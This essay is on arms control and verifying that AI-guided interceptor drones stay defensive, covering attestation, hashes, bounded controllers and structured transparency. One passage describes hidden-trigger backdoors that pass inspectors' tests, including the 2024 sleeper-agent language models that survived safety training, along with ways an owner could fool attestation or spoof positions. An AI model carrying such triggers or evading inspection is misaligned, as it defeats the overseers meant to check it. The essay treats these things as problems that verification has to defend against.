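The most basic criticism is that the designers were working on the wrong problem. Butfoy, in *Ameliorating the security dilemma*, sees some merit in non-offensive defence but finds it too mechanical, because it treats the security dilemma as a product of the structure of world politics. He thinks the dilemma affects only some states at some times, depending on how they see each other. He would add international regimes that change those perceptions, and he doubts that governments would adopt much of the military design. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*,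 starts from the opposite premise, that great powers always face the dilemma, and reaches the equally discouraging conclusion that it almost always leads them to compete for the means to security.

The end of the Cold War gives Butfoy some support. Gorbachev changed his policy before the forces changed, and by the time the 1990 treaty had removed the danger of a surprise attack, the political conflict behind that danger was already ending. But the dates also fit the answer a supporter of non-offensive defence can give, that the cuts made the political change believable when words alone had failed to.

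### What Ukraine adds

In early 2022, small Ukrainian units with portable anti-tank missiles ambushed Russian armoured columns on the roads to Kyiv, while artillery struck those that stopped. Russia withdrew from the region within six weeks. PDA claims that initial evidence "strongly suggests" Ukraine successfully used parts of confidence-building defence. The resemblance is close enough to be evidence for the web, but Ukraine also had a large ordinary army with hundreds of tanks and had never adopted the design.

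The war has also confirmed the first objection. Ukraine retook much land in 2022, when Russian lines were thin, but very little in its 2023 offensive, when Russia had dug in behind minefields and held the defender's advantage. Unterseher, who had argued for four decades for armies that stay on their own territory, wrote in March 2024 that Ukraine had no option but a counteroffensive, and doubted that it could succeed even with better Western weapons. A web works best before it has lost ground, so it has to be in place before the war.

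Russia attacked Ukraine, which had no prospect of conquering it. Stephen Walt sees the invasion as a clear case of the security dilemma, driven by fear of Ukraine's move towards the West. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, urges scepticism towards this use of the theory. Unterseher considers Russian expansion systemic and thinks the leadership uses fears of encirclement to serve its ambitions. If he is right, no posture could have reassured Moscow, and only the prospect of failure could have deterred it. Ukraine's defences did not deter Putin because he underestimated them and expected to win within days.

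Plans for Ukraine after the war return to the older designs. Unterseher proposes a confidence-building defence that Ukraine could afford and that would not provoke its neighbours. The Council on Foreign Relations has published a plan for layered territorial defence of the roughly 80 per cent of the country that Kyiv controls, as an alternative to NATO guarantees. *An armed nonalignment model for Ukraine’s postwar security* (Kavanagh, 2025) combines weapons for self-defence with neutrality and mutual assurances. All three plans would have to deal with Ukraine's long-range drones, which Ukraine is unlikely to give up and Russia would not regard as defensive.

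### When software can change a unit's role

The designers of non-offensive defence in the 1980s cared mainly about armies that could take and hold land, so Møller treated air and naval forces as auxiliary. The school counted a border barrier as strictly defensive even with long-range missiles behind it, although those missiles could strike people across the border. Cheap drones have made it easier for a country that cannot invade to attack, so a modern version would need limits on range and warheads as well as on tanks.

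The rule of judging the whole force still holds. A swarm of interceptor drones needs launchers, batteries, sensors and crews, and if these stay in fixed places at home, the drones are like the spiders in a spider-and-web defence, mobile forces that depend on a fixed home network. But a drone that steers by signals from that network may need only new software to find its own way, whereas new software can't keep a tank running once it has left its depots and used up its fuel.

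Suppose A's 60 infantry brigades, which counted for 0 in attack, are units of defensive drones, and an update lets them strike targets across the border as effectively as armoured brigades. A's attack strength rises from 120 to 300 while B's defence stays at 200. The two states are back in the first row of the table, as they were before the change from tanks to infantry, and B's satellites have detected no movement.

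Science for Peace's reply to Flanagan then fails, because it depended on offence taking longer to rebuild than defence takes to adjust. The attack strength in Boserup's inequalities has to include everything a state could convert to attack before its rival could respond, which was a small addition with tanks but may be most of the force with drones under software control.

The physical limits of the older designs remain useful. A short-range battery, a small warhead or a launcher fixed in concrete restrains a drone whatever code it runs, and replacing any of them in large numbers takes time and can attract attention. Treaty inspectors relied on the same principle when they checked that a state had removed a helicopter's weapons equipment. Japan's fighters show that a limit which depends on an aircraft's computer may last only until the next upgrade, and a limit that exists only in software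 is weaker still.

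## Verifying that an AI system serves only defence

Suppose a country installs 100 batteries of interceptor drones to protect its cities, and its neighbour wants to know whether the same drones could attack it. Each battery has a radar, a control computer and 40 interceptors in launch tubes. An AI model on each interceptor recognises incoming drones and steers towards them without a pilot. The neighbour's inspectors have to establish four things:

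1. The hardware cannot do serious harm across the border.
2. The software that the owner declared is the software that runs.
3. That software attacks only incoming weapons.
4. The owner has no undeclared interceptors, factories or software projects.

An owner who wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, just as an attacker looks for the weakest defence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this point about agreements on AI development in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. How good the weakest check has to be depends on how much the owner could gain by cheating.

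### Range, payload and basing

Inspectors can measure most of what the hardware can do. Suppose each interceptor's battery stores 250 watt-hours and its motors draw 1,500 watts at 250 kilometres an hour. It can then fly for 10 minutes and cover about 42 kilometres. But a drone attacking a building can fly more slowly. At 120 kilometres an hour, the same drone might draw only 500 watts, so it could fly for half an hour and cover 60 kilometres. Inspectors therefore need to measure the longest possible one-way flight, not the range an owner would quote for interceptions. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler suggests that objective technical benchmarks could show compliance without exposing how a system works. For example, inspectors could pick an interceptor at random and watch the owner fly it until the battery ran out.

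If the launchers stand 100 kilometres from the border, no interceptor launched from them can reach it. Payload matters too, because half a kilogram of explosive can wreck a parked aircraft. An interceptor that only rams its target carries no explosive. These checks prove what the hardware can do on the day of inspection. They fail if the owner later fits bigger batteries, or moves the drones by lorry, as Ukraine did when it sent quadcopters to Siberia. Inspectors would therefore have to number the interceptors, seal the tubes and return at short notice.

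Arms control has handled a similar problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the closed missile. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that trained experts on both sides could repeat this measurement and agree on the answer, but that no comparable measurement can reveal in advance that an AI system will do harm.

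### Whether the declared software is running

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. A drone's model may have millions of them. An owner will not give the weights to a rival, but can give their hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash in March matches the one in January, the file has not changed.

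The hash does not show that the interceptor is using the file. A dishonest computer could keep the approved weights in storage, hash them whenever inspectors ask, and fly with others. Remote attestation, a cryptographic report by a chip of which software it is running, is meant to close this gap. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
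2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter hashes the next piece of software before running it. Each piece then does the same for the next, ending with the weights, and the chip records every hash.
3. The inspectors send a random number, so the owner cannot replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the random number and the recorded hashes with its secret key.
5. The inspectors check the signature against the certificate, and the hashes against the agreed list.

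*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on identifying AI agents, gives the standard names for the parties. The battery would be the attester, the inspectorate would be the verifier, and the neighbour's government, which acts on the result, would be the relying party. The paper adds that knowing an AI agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it.

The procedure depends on the key staying secret. An owner who extracts the key from one chip can make any computer sign any report, and the owner has the chips, a laboratory and plenty of time. The chips' manufacturer also matters, because one in the owner's country could keep copies of the keys, and one in the neighbour's country could build in a way to switch the battery off.

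The record of such chips is poor. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for this purpose. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, so they have to replace the chip. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which data centres use to train AI, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. A few thousand cheap drone processors would be far easier to replace.

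Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware. Cloud companies already sell attestation, but Ansari finds that a version able to resist a state that has physical possession of the chip still needs research. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in the protected areas of small embedded processors, the kind a drone would carry. Ansari stresses that Nvidia's attestation in the H100 generation cannot cover a job spread over many chips. That limit would matter less for an interceptor, because its software can run on one chip.

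Ansari proposes a more modest standard, under which tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with nuclear safeguards. Inspectors who take apart 20 of 100 control computers at random will find at least one doctored computer about 90 per cent of the time if the owner has doctored 10, but only 20 per cent of the time if the owner has doctored one. Missing a small violation may be acceptable, because one battery with a doctored computer cannot win a war.

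Instead of relying on chips to report on themselves, Baker and colleagues suggest recording data traffic or power use with simple external devices that both sides design and check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a group of AI computers, as evidence that no undeclared work ran there. This does not settle whether the declared work was allowed. A similar recorder on a battery's data cable would show when new software arrived over the cable, but would miss software that a technician brought in on a memory stick.

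### Whether the software behaves defensively

Knowing exactly which software a system runs is of little use if nobody can tell how it will behave. A mathematical proof would show this, but it needs a precise specification, and nobody can define "hostile drone" in terms of camera pixels. Proofs also become harder as networks grow. In 2017 Stanford researchers proved some properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 artificial neurons each, far fewer than in the networks that recognise objects in video.

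Engineers can put a small, simple controller between the large network and the motors instead of proving anything about the network. Suppose an interceptor must never cross a line 20 kilometres inside its own border. The controller passes on a network command only if the drone could still stop before the line after carrying it out, and otherwise brakes.

A drone flying at 70 metres a second needs 245 metres to stop if it can slow by 10 metres a second every second. If the controller checks ten times a second, the drone might travel another 7 metres and speed up slightly between checks. The controller therefore has to intervene about 260 metres before the line.

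The proof has two steps. First, at launch, the drone can stop before the line. Second, if it can stop before the line at one check, it can also do so at the next, because the controller refuses any command that would leave it unable to. The drone therefore never crosses the line, whatever the network commands.

This holds only if the controller has the drone's correct position. Many drones calculate their position from satellite signals, and both armies in Ukraine broadcast false versions of these. An owner could send false signals to its own interceptors, so that the controller calculated a position near the capital while the drone crossed the border. The code, the hash and the proof would all be unchanged since the inspection. Motion sensors on the drone would make the deception harder, but the owner controls those as well.

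Inspectors can check the network itself only by testing it. If they ran 3,000 simulated and live engagements and the drone never tried to attack a target on the ground, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would do so in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, provided that real engagements resemble the tests.

A dishonest owner could train an AI system to pass inspectors' tests by behaving normally until it receives a particular trigger, such as a radio code broadcast only on the day of an attack. A 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible values, so a computer trying a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to test them all. Cryptographers showed in 2022 that a developer can hide such a response so well that no practical amount of testing will find it, assuming that standard digital signatures are secure. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained language models to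 write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Looking inside the network would help if anyone could interpret it reliably, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that experts would not yet accept the results of such research as conclusive. Inspectors could instead check how the owner trained the network. Baker and colleagues describe rerunning random segments of the declared training on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They warn that a cheater might fake records of training that never took place. A drone's network may be small enough for inspectors to repeat the whole training run. That would rule out secret changes to the weights, but the owner could still hide the trigger among millions of training images.

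A bounded controller limits the damage a network can do. Even if a trigger makes the network steer a drone towards an airfield across the border, the controller will stop the drone at the border, as long as it has the drone's correct position. Inspectors do not need to prove that the network is harmless if the parts around it prevent it from doing harm.

### Undeclared systems

The other checks apply only to batteries that inspectors know about. Research on finding hidden AI systems has concentrated on the data centres that train large models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assesses the main methods.

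The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden data centre could then contain roughly a million chips at most.

Inspectors at a small number of sites could follow new advanced chips from the factory to a monitored building, because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such inspections enough for now, but do not examine whether the countries concerned would allow them.

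Heat and power use can reveal large data centres, but small ones are harder to detect this way. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out on a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. A group of 100 chips fits in a shipping container and uses no more power than an ordinary mid-sized business.

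Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. They say this estimate is very uncertain, partly because intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Whistleblowers could reveal some of these sites. Baker and colleagues regard protected channels for whistleblowers as one of the few measures that are nearly ready, but they cannot say how well these channels would work where staff are loyal or afraid.

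Monitoring that is good enough when governments sign an agreement may not be good enough two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which the countries paused, which leaves less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds until month 18.9, though the exact figure depends on the assumptions.

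Verification is harder for interceptors, because a drone's recognition software needs so little computing power. Engineers could train an attacking version on a few dozen chips, far fewer than these methods can detect, and each drone can fly with a cheap processor that nobody tracks. Baker and colleagues admit that limits on military AI may miss such narrow applications.

Inspectors would have to count motors, battery cells, explosives and launch tubes. Measuring power use would not help much, because making a battery cell takes very roughly 50 times the energy that the cell can store. The cells for 1,000 interceptors a day would therefore require about half a megawatt, as much as many ordinary factories use. Supply records are more promising because a factory has to buy four or more motors for every drone. But civilian drones use the same motors, so a large drone industry would make it easier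 for the owner to hide interceptor production.

### Revealing only the agreed facts

Each of these checks involves showing a rival something about one's own defences. To limit what the rival learns, Drexler proposes structured transparency, an idea he takes from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), a paper mainly about personal data. The paper's simplest example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which shows whether a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

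Trask and colleagues explain why it is hard to share information safely. Anyone who receives it can copy it and use it for something else. Facts also come bundled together. For example, a driving licence that proves someone's age also shows their address. A trusted intermediary could pass on only the relevant fact, but someone would then have to oversee the intermediary.

They divide a solution into five parts. Applied to the battery:

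- Input privacy: a computer tests the weights without anyone seeing them.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from the result to the weights.
- Input verification: the weights really come from the battery.
- Output verification: the computer ran the agreed test.
- Flow governance: nobody can change these rules alone.

Drexler adds tools for controlling what inspectors learn. He also applies them to domestic security, where they raise different problems. The table shows how they apply to the interceptor battery.

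| Tool | What it does | At the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes sensitive details | Inspectors see test results without radar frequencies |
| Query budget | Limits the number of questions | 20 questions a year |
| Query filter | Allows only certain kinds of question | "Does the hash match?" but not "Where is the radar blind?" |
| Time window | Opens records only at certain times | Flight logs open after 90 days |
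| Filtered pattern discovery | AI searches all the data inside a secure computer and reports only agreed findings | The computer reports how many flights went towards the border |
| Multi-key permission | Requires several parties to approve access, which they can later withdraw | Owner, neighbour and a third country must all agree before anyone opens a launch tube |

The tools are stronger together. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, so without a filter, a clever inspector could use the year's budget to find the weakest square kilometre in a large country's radar coverage.

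Drexler cites as precedents Cold War agreements that allowed a limited number of inspections at missile sites and kept silos visible to satellites. Those agreements didn't depend on trusted software, as filtered pattern discovery does. A state that controlled the filter could make it overlook a violation, so other states would need a way to check the filter too.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

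Physicists have found a way to compare nuclear warheads without a go-between. Under a treaty to dismantle warheads, inspectors would want to confirm that each one was genuine, but an ordinary image of its interior would reveal the design. In 2014 a team led from Princeton proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a claim is true without disclosing anything else.

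The inspectors first choose a warhead from a deployed missile to serve as a template, because they can assume it is real. The host then has to show that another warhead matches it. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and strikes a panel of detectors. Suppose 300 neutrons would reach the first detector behind a genuine warhead and 700 would reach the second. The host knows these secret numbers, and before the test it secretly preloads the first detector with a count of 700 and the second with 300. If the warhead is genuine, both detectors read 1,000 after the test, as does every other detector on the panel, so the inspectors see a blank image and learn nothing about the design.

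If the second warhead is a fake that lets 450 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector reads 1,150. The host might try to hide this by preloading the detector with 550 instead of 700. To prevent this, the host has to prepare and seal two panels, and the inspectors toss a coin to decide which goes behind the template. Half the time, the doctored panel ends up behind the genuine template and gives the wrong total. After ten tests, each with new panels, a cheating host would have about one chance in a thousand of escaping detection. The team demonstrated the principle in 2016 with metal test objects.

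The method proves that two objects match but not that the template is a real warhead, so the inspectors take the template from a deployed missile. Similarly, a hash shows that the software matches the approved version but not that the approved version is safe.

Unlike the neutrons, which pass through the object itself, a hash reaches the inspectors through a computer that the owner controls. Zero-knowledge proofs for computer programs exist, but Ansari notes that they are too slow to cover the training of large AI models. Even a perfect proof that a program ran correctly would not show that the drone was running it. Inspectors could still use the neutron method to confirm that each interceptor's hardware matches an agreed design, with no larger battery or hidden charge, without learning how its sensors work.

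### Where arms control is hardest

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared all the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years to learn why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. They found that this depends on how closely a technology's military uses resemble its civilian ones, and on how widely it has spread through the economy and the armed forces. They summarise the findings in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

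If military and civilian versions of a technology look different, as with most warships and aircraft, inspectors can tell them apart from a distance. Nuclear technology looks much the same in both uses, so inspectors have to examine it closely. But it sits in a small number of special facilities, and a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's armed forces. When the two uses look alike and are also intermingled, inspectors have to look closely at systems that hold many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control and place AI in it, along with cyber capabilities. They expect AI to move other weapons into it too, because a new model could turn a civilian drone fleet into a military one in hours instead of months, though the chapter gives no measurements to support that speed.

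An interceptor battery is only partly in the dead zone. It is clearly military and stands on a known site, but the neighbour needs to tell defence from attack, and the software for both may be nearly the same. Examining that software closely could also reveal what the defence fails to recognise, which would show the neighbour how to get past it.

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that anyone could verify limits on large AI models without disclosing algorithms and training data. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because an agreed test could run inside a sealed computer that released only a pass or a fail. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Baker and colleagues accept that a determined state could get round their technical checks until researchers have made substantial progress.

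Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ready now | On-site inspection, rough monitoring of power use |
| Needs engineering | Locating chips by the time their signals take, registers of chips |
| Needs research | Attestation that can resist a state, counting a chip's operations, proof of how a model was trained |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several states approve |

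Ansari cites an estimate that built-in counters for chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If that is right, governments that started now would have them between about 2032 and 2034.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military systems visibly different from civilian ones. In the 1960s the superpowers launched satellites and based long-range missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s observers could tell the two apart because missiles stood in hardened underground silos while civilian rockets still used open launch pads, though neither side had made the change to help inspectors. Governments could now require separate hardware or networks for military AI, and rivals could require a similar visible difference between interceptors and attack drones.

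### Breakout by software update

Suppose the batteries stand 20 kilometres from the border, have passed every software check, and hold interceptors that carry small explosive charges. The owner then sends the interceptors a new model that recognises parked aircraft and a controller that no longer stops them at a set line. A 500-megabyte file takes 40 seconds to send over an ordinary fast connection, and all 4,000 interceptors can receive it at once. The first could cross the border five minutes after launch.

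If the inspectors request an attestation every hour, the attack could be over before the next request. If they request one every minute, they would see the wrong hash, but their government would have only minutes to act. The owner could also stop answering, and the neighbour would then have to guess whether the cause was a broken cable, jamming by a third country or the start of a war.

Banning updates would not work either. Ukraine had to adapt its interceptors within months when Russia switched to jet-powered drones, and defences with software that could not be updated would soon become useless. If the neighbour had to sign every update, it could block one the owner urgently needed, perhaps just before attacking. An agreement could require 30 days' notice of each change, but that would give an attacker 30 days to exploit the weakness the update was meant to fix.

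Dividing the software would let the owner update the network that recognises targets at any time, while the code that enforces the line stayed in a memory chip that cannot be rewritten. To remove the line, technicians would have to open every interceptor. At half an hour each, 4,000 interceptors would take 50 technicians five working days, and the broken seals would reveal the change. False satellite signals could still lead the drones across the border, so the agreement would also need limits that do not depend on any calculation by the drone.

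| Physical limit | How the owner could undo it | What it costs the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers set in concrete 100 km from the border | Carry the interceptors forward | A wide strip near the border has no cover |
| Battery built into the frame | Rebuild the drone | Shorter chases and less time to wait for a target |
| No explosive charge | Fit and wire a charge | The interceptor has to hit its target directly |
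| Take-off only from a rail in the launcher | Build new rails or change the drone | The battery cannot move to avoid attack |

Keeping the interceptors far from the border is the strongest safeguard, but small countries cannot do it. Nowhere in Israel, for example, is 100 kilometres from a foreign border. Distance is also weak by itself, because the interceptors can be moved. If each weighs 5 kilograms, all 4,000 weigh 20 tonnes, which a single large lorry could carry to the border overnight. With the sealed tubes and fixed rails, moving them would take several days of visible work.

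The number of days depends on the owner's capacity to refit the drones. A job that takes 50 technicians a week would take two hours with 1,000 technicians, or with 1,000 robots working at the same speed. Drexler expects AI to give states this kind of capacity, so the physical limits would provide less delay just as the defences became easier to build.

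## What disclosure reveals to an attacker

An inspector who confirms that a battery is legal usually also learns something about how to beat it. If a government proves to its neighbour that a city can stop 500 drones, the neighbour knows that if it launched 600, some would get through.

Suppose the city can stop exactly 500 drones at once, and a rival wants to be sure that at least 100 get through. If the rival knows this limit, it needs to send 600 drones, which cost $21 million at $35,000 each. If it knows only that the limit is between 400 and 800, it has to send 900 for $31.5 million, so knowing the exact number saves it a third of the cost.

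Disclosure can also help the owner, because a rival with only 400 drones may decide against attacking. The owner's gains and losses depend on how much it discloses.

| What the owner discloses | Drones needed to be sure that 100 get through | What else an attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| "We can stop 500" | 600 | Nothing more is needed |
| "Between 400 and 800" | 900 | The top of the range |
| "At least 400" | Unknown | Comparison with other cities |
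| "Meets the agreed standard" | Unknown | Any city that fails |

Even a lower bound can help an attacker choose a target, because a city that claims 250 looks weaker than one that claims 400. A pass-or-fail certificate, with the same standard for every city, avoids this until a city fails. Inspectors would then have to keep the failure secret until the owner had repaired the defence. They would also need a limit on questions, like Drexler's query budget, since nine yes-or-no questions such as "Can it stop 600?" are enough to find the exact figure between 400 and 800.

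Drexler's proposal needs an upper bound as well as a lower one. A neighbour who fears that the owner might refit its interceptors for an attack wants to know the maximum number it could have, and so does an attacker. If an agreement allows the city 1,600 interceptors and the defence fires two at each drone, everyone knows that the defence can stop at most 800 drones.

### What an inspector can learn

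The number of interceptors is among the easier facts to live with, because the owner can build more. Other facts are harder to change.

| What inspection may expose | How an attacker could use it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gaps | Fly up a valley that the radar cannot see | Add or move radars |
| Interceptor numbers | Send more drones than the defence can engage | Build more |
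| Sensor limits | Fly lower, or use smaller drones, than the sensor can detect | Develop a new sensor, which may take years |
| Response rules | Follow an airliner's route because the defence holds fire there | Change the rule, and risk shooting at airliners |
| Software flaws | Crash the control computer as the attack begins | Patch the flaw, if the owner knows of it |
| Weights of the recognition model | Rehearse attacks in private until one works | Retrain the model |

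The weights need particular care because anyone who has them can calculate how a small change to each part of an image would alter the network's answer. An attacker can adjust the paint on a simulated drone and repeat the calculation until the network classifies the drone as a bird. A computer that tests 1,000 designs a second can test 86 million in a day. Without the weights, the attacker would have to fly painted drones at the real defence, and each attempt would show the defender what attack was being prepared. The method also works on physical objects. In 2017 American researchers put a few stickers on a stop sign, and a recognition network classified it as a speed-limit sign in most of their images.

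Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. Images that deceive one network often deceive others trained for the same task, so an attacker can develop them on its own network. Every interceptor also carries a copy of the weights, and an attacker may recover it if the interceptor lands intact across the border. Inspectors can avoid adding to the risk by checking a hash of the weights and running tests inside a sealed computer. Even then, they should report only the number of failures, such as 12 misses in 3,000 simulated drones. That number does little harm, but a list of the 12 would show an attacker how to evade the network.

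### Too little transparency or too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem explains much of the world's military spending. Two rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power while spending less. A state can remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't make such agreements, by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. In their account, states refuse because of what else the inspectors would see.

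Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Any deal has to meet two requirements. The first is transparency, meaning that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out a discount for the future, that requires

[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where t is the chance that monitoring exposes a secret effort in a given period, λ the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, and k its cost. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than after being caught, and S is what the two sides together save by having a deal. The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose, because the deal ends whether the effort succeeds or monitoring exposes it. The right side is what it can expect to gain.

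With invented values of 10 for S, 60 for G, 1 for k and 0.1 for λ, monitoring has to catch cheating at least 44 per cent of the time. If faster factories raise λ to 0.15, the minimum rises to 76 per cent.

The second requirement is security. The more inspectors see, the better their government would do in a war, and beyond some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose it reaches that point when monitoring can catch 60 per cent of cheating. Any detection rate between 44 and 60 per cent then supports an agreement with the slower factories, but no rate supports one with the faster factories.

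This is a problem for Drexler, who expects production to become much faster. In the same model, though, a large surplus of defences would help by shrinking the gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman likewise note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when everyone has 100. If the surplus cut G from 60 to 40, the minimum with the faster factories would fall from 76 to 41 per cent, and a deal would be possible again.

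### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of his Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to look there, because the palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office was responsible for concealing it. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the office also protected him, so inspections could have revealed information useful for an attack on him.

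The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein during the weapons inspections in Iraq. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took Iraq's obstruction of the inspections as evidence that it had something to hide, and invaded in 2003.

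In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) puts more weight on a different obstacle, that Iraq had little reason to believe the United States would ever lift the sanctions, whatever Iraq disclosed. Both explanations could be true, but the first calls for better-designed inspections and the second for a promise that the other side can believe.

Arms agreements have succeeded where inspectors were unnecessary or saw little. The naval treaties of the 1920s and early 1930s limited battleships without inspections, because nobody could hide a ship that took years to build in an open dock. The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers worried that France, as well as enemies,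 would learn of the shortages, because France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

During the first negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. By the time of the 1987 treaty, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals objected to inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. The treaty allowed much less inspection than the United States had first proposed. At one production plant, for example, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) lists this kind of control over what inspectors learn, which the inspected state can demonstrate, among the factors that decide whether a new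 monitoring technology helps arms control or espionage.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of global arming over the past two centuries, but this figure does not measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what is being limited. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think it would be mild for a ban on building superintelligent AI, because satellites can already detect the huge data centres the project would need, and a state could keep those data centres separate from its military computers. They accept that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many small sites. Interceptor drones are a harder case, because the software that inspectors want to check is part of the defence that the owner wants to protect.

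An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the United States and China might accept limited monitoring of advanced AI to get warning of each other's progress, without capping that progress. This would reduce the danger of surprise, but a state that receives a warning still needs a response ready.

### Defences that can stand being known

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret. Modern ciphers follow this principle. The American government chose its current encryption standard through a public competition in which researchers tried to break one another's designs. Even with the design public, a machine testing a billion billion 128-bit keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Engineers kept one of the ciphers for early digital mobile phones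 secret, but researchers reconstructed it and then broke it.

Security researchers have argued for decades against protecting a system by hiding how it works, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies this argument to AI. The principle carries over to physical defences only in part. A cryptographic key is small and its owner can replace it in seconds if it leaks, but a radar's blind spot may be caused by a mountain, which its operator cannot move.

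How much a defence loses by disclosure depends on where its strength comes from:

- **Secrecy.** Launchers that survive because nobody knows where they are, or a recognition model with unknown weaknesses, may fail once the facts are out.
- **Quantity.** If 50,000 troops fill ten mountain passes, an attacker who learns this gains nothing except a reason to stay at home. The same holds for interceptors while a treaty keeps the attacker's numbers low.
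- **Proof.** A program with a mathematical proof can be public, code and all. But the proof also lists its assumptions, and those are where an attacker will look.

In Drexler's final arrangement, security depends on the quantity of defences and on proof. During the build-up it would depend much more on secrecy, so inspections would be most dangerous when the two sides trusted each other least. A side could not hide a weakness for long by refusing to disclose its defences, because a rival with strong defences has every reason to show them, and the refusal would then suggest weakness.

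A state can publish limits on its weapons and still keep some secrets about them. In 1979 the Carter administration planned to shuffle 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters in the American West. Soviet planners could know the number of missiles and the position of every shelter, and would still have to hit all 4,600 to be sure of destroying the missiles. Crews would open ports in the shelter roofs so that satellites could count the missiles, then move the missiles again. Ronald Reagan cancelled the scheme in 1981. A modern version would have to defeat sensors that might follow the missiles from one shelter to the next.

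The war in Ukraine suggests that the total number of weapons is less sensitive than their positions. The Stimson Center's *Balancing Secrecy and Oversight* reports that the Biden administration regularly published the scale and nature of its arms shipments to Kyiv. The center's *OPSEC and Defense Trade Transparency* identifies troop movements, operational plans and the location of certain installations as the details that could be too dangerous to release. The shipment figures are weak evidence, though, because they did not show Russia how many interceptors Ukraine had left on a given night.

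Delaying disclosure helps protect information that goes out of date. A three-month-old flight log gives an attacker little idea of where the drones are now, but it may still show which valley they never cover. The delay has to give the owner time to change whatever the record reveals, but end before a cheat can profit from what is still hidden. If software can turn a defence into an attack within minutes, no delay meets both conditions.

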